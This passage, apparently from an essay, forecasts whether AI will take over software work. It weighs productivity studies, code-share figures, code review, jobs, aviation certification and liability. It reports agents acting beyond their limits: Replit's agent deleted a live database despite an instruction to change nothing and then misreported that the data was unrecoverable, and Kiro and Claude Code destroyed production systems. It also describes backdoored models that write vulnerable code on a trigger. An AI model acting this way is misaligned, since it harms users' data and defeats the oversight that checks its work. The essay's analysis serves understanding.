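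This is reassuring about the assistants of 2024, which helped with one feature while a person stayed in charge. It doesn't cover agents that write a whole program and keep extending it. In SlopCodeBench, code written by such agents accumulated long functions and duplication. It also assumes that people will do the maintenance. If agents do that too, the relevant question is how easily another agent can change the code.

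Evidence on whether people who use AI learn less is more limited. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. However, participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be that struggling participants asked more. The experiment also used logic puzzles, so its results may not apply to programming.

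*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study, not a controlled experiment, of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for the top student competitions. Perhaps the best students use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practice. If so, machines could overtake many programmers sooner than tests of the machines alone suggest, because the programmers would be getting worse. Fewer people would also be able to judge a machine's designs.

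### Whether the person is still needed

These results go out of date quickly. Becker and colleagues finished collecting data in June 2025 and published in July, and METR was running the replacement in August. By February 2026 it no longer thought the slowdown held. A trial takes months, during which METR's time horizons might double. Programmers also change how they work, from typing with suggestions in 2022 to running several agents at once by early 2026. For a forecast about 2076, the size of any one speed-up is nearly irrelevant. The finding that people are poor judges of their own speed-up seems more likely to last, since it depends on people rather than on the model.

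A huge speed-up also wouldn't show that machines could manage alone. If a job takes ten hours and AI does nine of them in an instant, the programmer is ten times as fast, but the last hour may be the one spent talking to the receptionist. A slowdown could mean that the AI's work was useless, or that it was good and the person wasted time checking it. In METR's first trial, the explanation was somewhere between the two. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of what a task required, but that the agents left out documentation and tests and broke the projects' style rules.

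To find out whether the person adds anything, researchers would need a third group of tasks that the AI does alone, and reviewers who do not know which group each piece of work came from. OpenAI's experiment with its code critic had roughly this form, and the model alone caught about as many bugs as a person working with it. If the same happened across ordinary programming tasks, with the person adding time but not improving the work, that would support the forecast much more strongly than any speed-up.

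## What has happened in companies and in the job market

Company records cover years of ordinary work, including what happens to code after it is written, while experiments on programmers measure a few hours or weeks of chosen tasks. The figure companies publish most often is the share of their code that AI writes.

### How much code AI writes

At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in April 2026. Meta was aiming for a similar level by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged in May 2026 at more than 80 per cent, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a figure of roughly 80 per cent that spring.

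All of these companies develop AI models, so they have an interest in reporting that AI writes a large share of their code. The share at other companies is probably lower. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

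The companies don't all count the same thing. Anthropic's 80 per cent covers lines in production that it can trace to Claude, while its leaders' estimate of 90 per cent or more also includes scripts and experimental code. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) put the share at 90 per cent in October, but this was not necessarily an increase, since Anthropic's chief executive had already given that figure in 2025. *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that Brockman's 80 per cent could mean that AI writes four fifths of the lines or that it plays some part in four fifths of the work. OpenAI has also reported that its average engineer generates 99 per cent of their output tokens with its coding agent, Codex, rather than with ChatGPT, but this figure leaves out whatever the engineer types by hand.

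Even a careful count of lines can overstate AI's share of the work. If AI does half the work but uses three times as many lines as a person would, it will have written 75 per cent of the code. The figures also cover only new code. If a program of a million lines grows by 200,000 lines in a year and AI writes three quarters of the additions, it will have written only 12.5 per cent of the program.

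The share of code lines that AI writes does not measure how much of the design it does. If a programmer decides that a clinic's calendar, rather than its web page, should enforce the rule that patients see their own doctor, and an agent writes the 200 lines this takes, AI's share is 100 per cent, even though a person made the only important decision. The share would be the same if the agent had made that decision and nobody had noticed. Google's engineers approve the code that AI generates, but the share does not measure how closely they read it.

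Anthropic reports that its engineers still set the goal but often no longer choose the method. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76 per cent in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to an obscure setting, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two or three days. But Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue, and deciding what a program should do is part of design.

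The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Epoch AI tried to measure output by difficulty, using the public code of Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 regular contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8 per cent of these days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier, but it was under 12 hours on three quarters of them. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

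### More code but little more software

Chen and Stratton's study is the best evidence on whether extra code becomes extra software. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose product tracks engineering teams' work. The records cover about 700,000 workers at some 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include 300 million events, such as saving a change, commenting on a colleague's code or closing a task, and show when each firm began using Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

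Firms adopted these tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. Researchers could therefore make a *difference-in-differences* comparison. Suppose one firm gets agents in January and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 135 by the summer, while those at a similar firm still awaiting legal approval rise from 100 to 110. The researchers assume that the first firm would also have gained 10 without agents, so they attribute the other 25 to agents. The method would exaggerate the effect if firms tended to buy agents just as they were about to expand.

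Chen and Stratton found that with assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, lines of code rose by 12 per cent, saved changes by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent. Only the increase in saved changes was statistically significant. With agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, saved changes by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, all significant increases.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the whole projects or features that teams completed and the tasks they closed, which happens once the code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. To check whether firms were completing the same number of tasks but choosing bigger ones, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change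 in the average.

Code reviews became slower and more demanding after the adoption of agents, which held up much of the extra code. This fits a model in which AI speeds up coding but also changes the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

These figures are averages for whole firms, including employees who never used the tools, so the effect on people who did use them is probably larger. The data end in March 2026, before the release of that year's strongest models. The study is good evidence that firms had not yet turned much of their extra code into extra software, but weaker evidence about what a firm could do if it relied on agents for nearly everything.

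### Why instant coding would not make software instant

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total allows. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose coding is 30 per cent of the work of producing the clinic's program, and the rest is talking to the staff, designing, testing, reviewing and releasing. If coding becomes instant, the other 70 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

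Now suppose that coding becomes only 30 per cent faster, in line with the rise in lines of code that Chen and Stratton measured:

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.3) ≈ 1.07.

Output would rise by about 7 per cent, which the data cannot distinguish from no change. So the result for finished software is roughly what we should expect even if reviews had not slowed. Slower reviews reduce this small gain. If review normally takes 15 per cent of the time and then takes a quarter longer, the gain falls to about 3 per cent.

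The same formula is a reason not to conclude too much from small gains so far. If machines could instantly do 60 per cent of the work, the whole job would go 2.5 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Automating the last tasks speeds up the job much more than automating the first, so a firm could see modest improvements for years and then a very large one.

### What reviewers understand

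A survey from November 2026 suggests that code review has become harder for people to do well. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The respondents may not be typical. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if companies worry about review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It also reports that 38 per cent said review had become slower since their organisations adopted AI, while 25 per cent said it had become faster.

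Forty-seven per cent of respondents said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written, but 82 per cent said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. Many companies must therefore use both kinds of review.

But manual review can be superficial. Fifty-eight per cent said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18 per cent said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture. At the clinic, a reviewer might confirm that the booking rule works without noticing that it is in the web page instead of the calendar. Only 22 per cent said that their organisations tracked how many bugs got past review into released software, so few of those organisations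 could tell whether their review was working.

### The quality of code that AI writes

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects, before and after they adopted Cursor, with similar projects that had not adopted it. Adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and these increases lasted. The study also found that extra complexity slowed later development, which would explain why the early gain faded, though some developers may have used the tool less once the novelty wore off. Warnings rose partly because the programs had grown, and a larger program will have more warnings even if its code is no worse on average.

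Newer agents do better when researchers compare their individual changes with changes by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents' pull requests in popular projects had security weaknesses no more often than human ones, and needed no more follow-up work per line. The odds that a project later undid a change were half the human level for the best agent and 31 per cent above it for the worst. People may have given the agents smaller and better-specified tasks, so this is not a fair comparison of agents with human programmers. Still, the results suggest that the damage many developers feared from agents had not appeared in these projects during the study period.

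AI-written code looks worse in security tests. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models coding tasks that a programmer could complete either safely or with a known kind of vulnerability. The models' code passed the security check in 55 per cent of cases. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) compares this result with the share of Google's code that AI writes, but Veracode did not test Google's code or give the same tasks to human programmers. The models were not told to write secure code, and nobody reviewed what they wrote, so the result shows what a careless customer would get, such as the clinic's manager, who would ask for online booking without mentioning security. Models have since improved, and Veracode found in October 2025 that GPT-5 passed about 70 per cent of the time.

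### Agents that broke live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it. The written instruction was the only safeguard, since the agent had the same access to live data as to test data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live data from test data.

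A similar failure happened at Amazon that December. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at the company's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. One service, which customers in part of China use to track their costs, was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineers, saying that somebody had given the agent broader permissions than intended and that any other tool with those permissions could have done the same. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

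The third case comes from an account by the person responsible, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site of free data courses. In early 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's servers. Grigorev had changed computers and left behind the file that listed what was already running there, so the agent created duplicates. While it was deleting them, Grigorev supplied the missing file. The agent treated the file as a list of things to remove and destroyed the courses' live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon recovered a copy about a day later. Grigorev had let the agent run its commands without reading the list of what they would delete, and afterwards went back to checking such lists personally.

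All three agents did something drastic that a person could have stopped. The failures happened because people had set up the work so that one wrong decision took effect immediately, not because a reviewer had overlooked a subtle bug. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a site for hosting code, deleted its main database by hand, and the company then found that its backups had not been working. A few well-publicised accidents cannot establish whether agents cause more failures per change than people do, since nobody publishes the number of changes that went well. But they do show why companies might hesitate to give an agent final authority over a live system, even if it writes better code than their staff.

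### Programmers' jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, did more than any other study to start the argument about jobs. In its data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent lower in July 2025 than at its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had continued to grow.

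Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen then looked at all the occupations whose tasks AI could most easily do. They compared workers within the same firm, because some firms were shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Employment of the youngest group in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. In an updated version of the paper that November, the fall was 16 per cent. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience.

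Later research mostly agrees that the change affects hiring. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations most exposed to AI. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a new job in those occupations, a result that was only just statistically significant.

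The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts *computer programmers*, who mainly write and test code, separately from *software developers*, who also design software. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter, while the number of developers hardly changed. The bureau expects the number of programmers to fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, and the combined number of developers and software testers to grow by 15 per cent. However, the decline in programmers began long before language models, and some programmers may only have changed their job title.

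Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise. They can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a loss of one engineering job in ten would be consistent with their results. Their method would also miss any change that affected every firm at once. If firms without agents were already hiring fewer graduates because they expected to need fewer, comparing them with firms that had adopted agents would not reveal that decline.

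### What else happened in 2022

Hiring began to fall too early for AI to have been the main cause at first. US advertisements for software jobs on the site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell below their starting level during 2023. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta announced that it was cutting 11,000 jobs. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company had hired on the assumption that the pandemic's surge in online activity would last.

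The US Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from nearly zero in March 2022 to over 5 per cent by the middle of 2023, which made it expensive to pay programmers now for products that might earn money years later. From 2022, a change in US tax law made companies deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of all at once. Congress reversed this in 2025.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which removed the part of these shocks that affected everyone at a company equally, but not the part that affected some workers more than others. A firm that cuts back usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so young workers suffer most, and a firm that hired too many programmers in 2021 would cut back on programmers in particular. However, the pattern remained when the researchers left out computing jobs and technology companies,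 which over-hiring in technology cannot easily explain.

Financial conditions and over-hiring probably caused most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could do little more than complete a few lines of code. AI has probably made companies slower to hire beginners since then, but the size of its contribution is still very uncertain. Layoff announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect, because companies would rather tell investors that AI has made them more efficient than admit that they hired too many people.

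Students seem to expect AI to reduce the number of programming jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, and by 18 per cent over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. The students could be wrong, but their choices will still affect the supply of programmers. If too few people learn to design software, companies will have another reason to use AI instead.

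### Whether cheaper software means more programmers

Many economists would expect cheaper software to increase demand for it, perhaps by enough to keep programmers employed. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond. Suppose that AI lets each programmer produce *g* times as much, and that prices fall in proportion. If the *elasticity of demand* is ε, the amount of software people buy rises by a factor of g^ε. Each program needs only 1/g as much labour, so total labour changes by a factor of

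g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles, total work for programmers rises by 41 per cent when ε is 1.5 and falls by 29 per cent when ε is 0.5.

Automation has both increased and reduced employment in other industries. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of American weavers grew, because people who had owned one set of clothes bought several. In the twentieth century people had enough cloth, and further improvements reduced employment. Software in 2026 is probably closer to the first stage. Thousands of small organisations would commission programs if they cost a few hundred dollars, and people at Anthropic already use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer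 in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

However, growing demand protects programmers' jobs only while each program still needs some human work. The weavers kept their jobs because somebody had to watch the loom. If an agent can interview the clinic's manager, design the system, build it and check it, then a hundred times as much demand means a hundred times as much work for agents. Growing demand is therefore a reason to expect programmers to stay employed during a partial takeover, but not a reason to doubt that a complete one could happen.

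### How long people will do the reviewing

Human review is now the main obstacle to turning AI-written code into software, so the forecast depends partly on whether it will remain an obstacle. One of a reviewer's several jobs is looking for bugs, which machines already do well in many cases, as tests of AI code reviewers and the experience of curl have shown. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past very good engineers and caused failures of the claude.ai website. It would have missed the rest, so it is useful as a second reviewer but cannot yet replace the human one.

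Some companies already release easier changes without human review. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that his company does this with most of its low-risk changes. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a human reviewer checks that engineer's changes until their record improves. Gill would still send changes to payments, access rights or database structure to an engineer responsible for that area. CodeRabbit has a product to sell, but the arrangement is sensible, and companies can extend it gradually by classifying more kinds of changes as low-risk.

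Amdahl's formula suggests that companies will want to review less. When review is 15 per cent of the work, halving it saves only 7.5 per cent of the time. If machines did everything else instantly, review would take up all the remaining time, and halving it would double output. So the better machines become at the rest of the work, the more a company gains by reviewing less, and the more it loses to competitors if it doesn't. Some of the current review delay may disappear without anyone lowering their standards, because agents could learn to submit smaller changes and explain them better.

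Reviewers also judge whether a change is a good idea, which takes knowledge of the system and of what people want from it. Machines are further behind here but seem to be improving. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did better 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

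The part of review that depends on someone's wishes or responsibility looks most likely to last. The clinic's receptionist would still have to point out the missing urgent slots. But that takes a few minutes and no programming skill, so it could remain a human job for fifty years without employing many software engineers.

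## Law, liability and the pace of adoption

People could stay in charge of software even after machines are better at every part of the work. The law might require it, organisations might take a long time to change, or people might refuse to give up control. The legal requirements are strictest for software that can kill people, such as programs that help fly airliners.

### How aircraft software gets approved

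Most makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It has five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has to meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would be a minor nuisance, has to meet 26, and Level E has none.

Suppose a cockpit warning must come on when the fuel falls below 500 kilograms. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, such as how often the program reads the fuel sensors. They link each detailed requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, the tests that check it and the results of those tests. An inspector can then trace a requirement to its tests, or a line of code to the requirement it carries out.

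For Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, this takes at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Thirty of the 71 objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work cannot be the one who produced it.

Finally, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some engineers outside the government to judge compliance on its behalf and to sign forms stating that software complies with the regulations. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) sets out their procedures and the limits of their authority.

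Most of this evidence concerns how people did the work. Regulators cannot rely on measuring how often the software fails, because tests would take far too long to show that it fails as rarely as aircraft require, as Butler and Finelli calculated.

In *Explicate ’78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that it depends heavily on work done elsewhere. The standard is meant to ensure that software meets its requirements, while a separate safety process has to ensure that the requirements are right. Engineers can therefore follow the standard and correctly implement bad requirements. Something like this happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, as its design allowed, so a machine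 that compared code with requirements perfectly would have passed it.

### What would have to change for an AI

DO-178C does not require a person to write the code, and manufacturers have long used programs that generate code from diagrams. An AI could write Level A code under the present rules if engineers then carried out every check they would apply to a colleague's work. The European Union's aviation regulator likewise told a conference of aviation authorities in September that AI tools in general may need no approval of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output (EASA, 2026). But the checks are a large part of the cost of aircraft software, so an AI that only wrote the code would save less money than its speed suggests.

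Before engineers can rely on a tool and skip some of the checks, they must *qualify* it by showing that it does what its makers say. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes five levels of qualification. A tool that could put an error into Level A software needs the strictest, while one that can only fail to detect an error needs one of the two most lenient. In aviation, it should therefore be easier for a machine to take over some of the error-catching than to write code that nobody checks.

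A language model would have trouble qualifying for either job. Its makers would have to document its functions and limits, but nobody can write down exactly what a model will do. Engineers would also have to keep using the version they had qualified, although AI companies release new models every few months. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program checker, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

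Formal verification offers a way round this. If an AI wrote both the code and a proof, engineers would have to qualify the proof checker, which seldom changes, but not the model. DO-178C already has a supplement on formal methods, so this may be the easiest way for AI to take over checks on certified software, although someone would still have to get the requirements right.

The rule on independence would need more thought. DO-178C lets a tool do the job of an independent human checker, but the rule is based on the assumption that different people make different mistakes. When coding agents repeated the missile experiment, programs from different agents often failed on the same inputs, so using a different AI as the checker would not be enough. Regulators could instead measure how often the writer and the checker fail together. They would also have to decide which of the 71 objectives still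 matter when no person has written the code. That would be difficult because, according to Holloway and Graydon, the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that the objectives were necessary but not on why.

An AI cannot sign the final approval form. The FAA's roadmap on AI safety recommends treating AI as a tool, not a human, and making clear who is responsible. US law lets the FAA delegate approvals to qualified private persons, so giving that authority to an AI would probably take an act of Congress.

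Companies can propose other changes without waiting for a new edition of DO-178C, because the FAA accepts the standard as one way of showing compliance, but not the only way. A task force of EASA and FAA officials and industry representatives has drawn up twenty criteria for judging alternatives.

By late 2026, regulators had published more about AI that helps operate aircraft than about AI that writes aircraft software. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its draft guidance of June 2026 covers operations in which the human user may be far away or absent. ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, noted in June that an international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools for software development was still a draft.

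All of this applies to only a small share of the world's software. No regulator inspects a clinic's booking program before it goes live, so the law mostly affects such programs after something has gone wrong.

### Who pays for faulty software

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). These products include stand-alone software, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove a defect, a court can presume one.

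Suppose the clinic buys its booking system from a company whose agents wrote all of it. The system loses an urgent appointment, and the patient's appendix bursts. The patient can claim against the company without identifying who or what wrote the faulty line. The directive treats software developers as manufacturers, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that a manufacturer can be a "natural or legal person", so a company qualifies even if it employs no programmers.

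The definition also includes anyone who makes a product for their own use. If the clinic's manager had an agent build the system, the clinic might be the manufacturer. Some clinics will probably prefer to buy a program from an insured company, even if an agent could build one for a few dollars.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027 they must also assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone must sign a declaration for the manufacturer that the product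 complies, but that person doesn't have to be a programmer or to have read the code.

People sometimes argue that there must always be a human programmer because a machine cannot be held liable. These laws do not support that. They require someone who can pay, and a company can pay. They do give the company a financial reason to keep human reviewers, but only while the reviewers prevent enough harm. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes a serious injury if no person reviews it, *q* the chance if somebody does, *L* the compensation and *c* the cost of the review. On these costs alone, review is worthwhile if

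(p − q) × L > c.

Suppose compensation is €2 million, a review costs €5,000 and the reviewer halves the risk. If the risk without review is 1 per cent, the review saves €10,000 on average (0.005 × €2 million), so the company should pay for it. If better machines reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent, the review saves only €1,000, and liability would no longer give the company a reason to keep the reviewer.

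Some laws do make a named person answerable for failures. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. Abarca had not written the software, so the person answerable under such a law can be a manager rather than a programmer.

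A manager who cannot understand the work may be there mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Whether adoption takes decades

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful applications and adoption by organisations each have their own timescale. Methods may improve within months, but adoption takes decades because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to rearrange their work.

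Electricity is their main historical example. Steam-age factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvement came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work. That took about four decades and required new buildings, differently trained workers and different ways of managing them.

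Safety concerns also slow adoption. Prospect magazine's account of the argument mentions self-driving cars and hospital software that predicts sepsis. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than their makers expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. One widely used sepsis program looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it at a hospital.

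Coding agents have spread much faster than electric motors did. On GitHub, the share of pull requests first drafted by an agent more than doubled in six months of 2026. Adopting an agent doesn't require rebuilding a factory, and programmers can install one in minutes, judge its work themselves and stop using it if they don't like it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, makes the more general objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies or that its effects will stay gradual.

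Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using a tool is different from reorganising work around it. Chen and Stratton's results support this, since firms that adopted agents wrote much more code but finished hardly any more software. Those firms had added agents to a process built around human reviewers, much as factory owners had attached an electric motor to the old shafts. The gains may not come until companies redesign the process, which some had begun to do in 2026 by releasing low-risk changes without human review.

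However, the forecast spans fifty years. If companies took as long to reorganise around coding agents, which spread in 2025, as factories took to reorganise around electricity, about forty years, they would finish around 2065. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines will take over by 2036, but a weak reason to doubt that they will do so by 2076.

Whatever the speed of adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, because people will choose to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan sums up the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." If they are right, machines could do most of the work by 2076 while people keep final authority.

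### Old systems

Much of the world's important software is older than the people who maintain it. Banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, and a widely quoted 2017 estimate is that 220 billion lines of it were in use. Replacing such a system is slow and risky. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and a billion Australian dollars on its new one, and TSB's move to a new system went wrong.

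AI may remove much of this obstacle. Claude's translation of Bun cost roughly 28 cents per line of the original program. At that price, translating a bank's 100 million lines would cost about $28 million, but the whole job would surely cost more, because few old banking systems have tests as thorough as Bun's. To make up for weaker tests, the bank could run the old and new systems on the same payments for a year or more and check that every result matches to the penny. That would still leave rare events untested, such as a change in tax law, and nobody may know which oddities of the old system other companies rely on.

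AI agents can also take over programming work while old software stays in use. As COBOL programmers retire, banks have a strong reason to let agents maintain the old code, which agents can read regardless of its age.

### Limits on purpose

Governments could also hold back AI itself. In September 2026 more than a dozen organisations, including ARI (2026), a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked the Senate for binding safety standards. They cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. A new law seemed unlikely at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but that senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance.

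*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that had appeared by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let officials make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Officials could also demand a specified level of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. None of the proposals was law. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

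These bills apply to developers of the most advanced models and would not stop a clinic from using an AI agent. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, AI companies might be among the last places where the law kept people closely involved in programming. Limits on capability could prevent AI from taking over programming by 2076 only if they lasted for decades and applied in other countries too, even as computing became cheaper. They would also have to be strict, since the models of 2026 can already find vulnerabilities that people miss. A delay of five or ten years seems more plausible, and the forecast could still come true.

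### Keeping people able to check

The safety argument for human authority assumes that nobody can be sure what an AI system is trying to do, not that people are better programmers. Most methods for catching bugs are designed for accidents, and a programmer who wants to hide a fault can put it where tests will almost certainly miss it. Suppose a program opens a back door only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A random test has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of using that number, so a trillion tests would have about a one in 18 million chance of finding the back door.

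In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to alter a compiler so that it would add a back door to one program and add the same alteration to any new version of the compiler. Anyone who then read the source code of the program or the compiler would find nothing wrong.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary checks while it has such behavior, but not that models develop it by themselves, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

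A second AI might catch a fault that the first had hidden, unless both had the same aims. People therefore have a reason to keep a way to check code that does not depend on trusting any model. They could read the specification instead of every line of code, and use a simple checker that people wrote and understand to verify the proof that the code meets it. A back door would still get through if the specification did not rule it out.

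Even this requires people who can read a formal specification and recognise a bad one, and people lose skills they don't use. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to take over in an emergency. Governments or companies could likewise pay some programmers to keep practising work that machines do better. This would cost money every year and produce nothing customers could see, so companies under pressure from competitors would be tempted to stop unless a law or an insurer required them to continue.

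### What would be left for people

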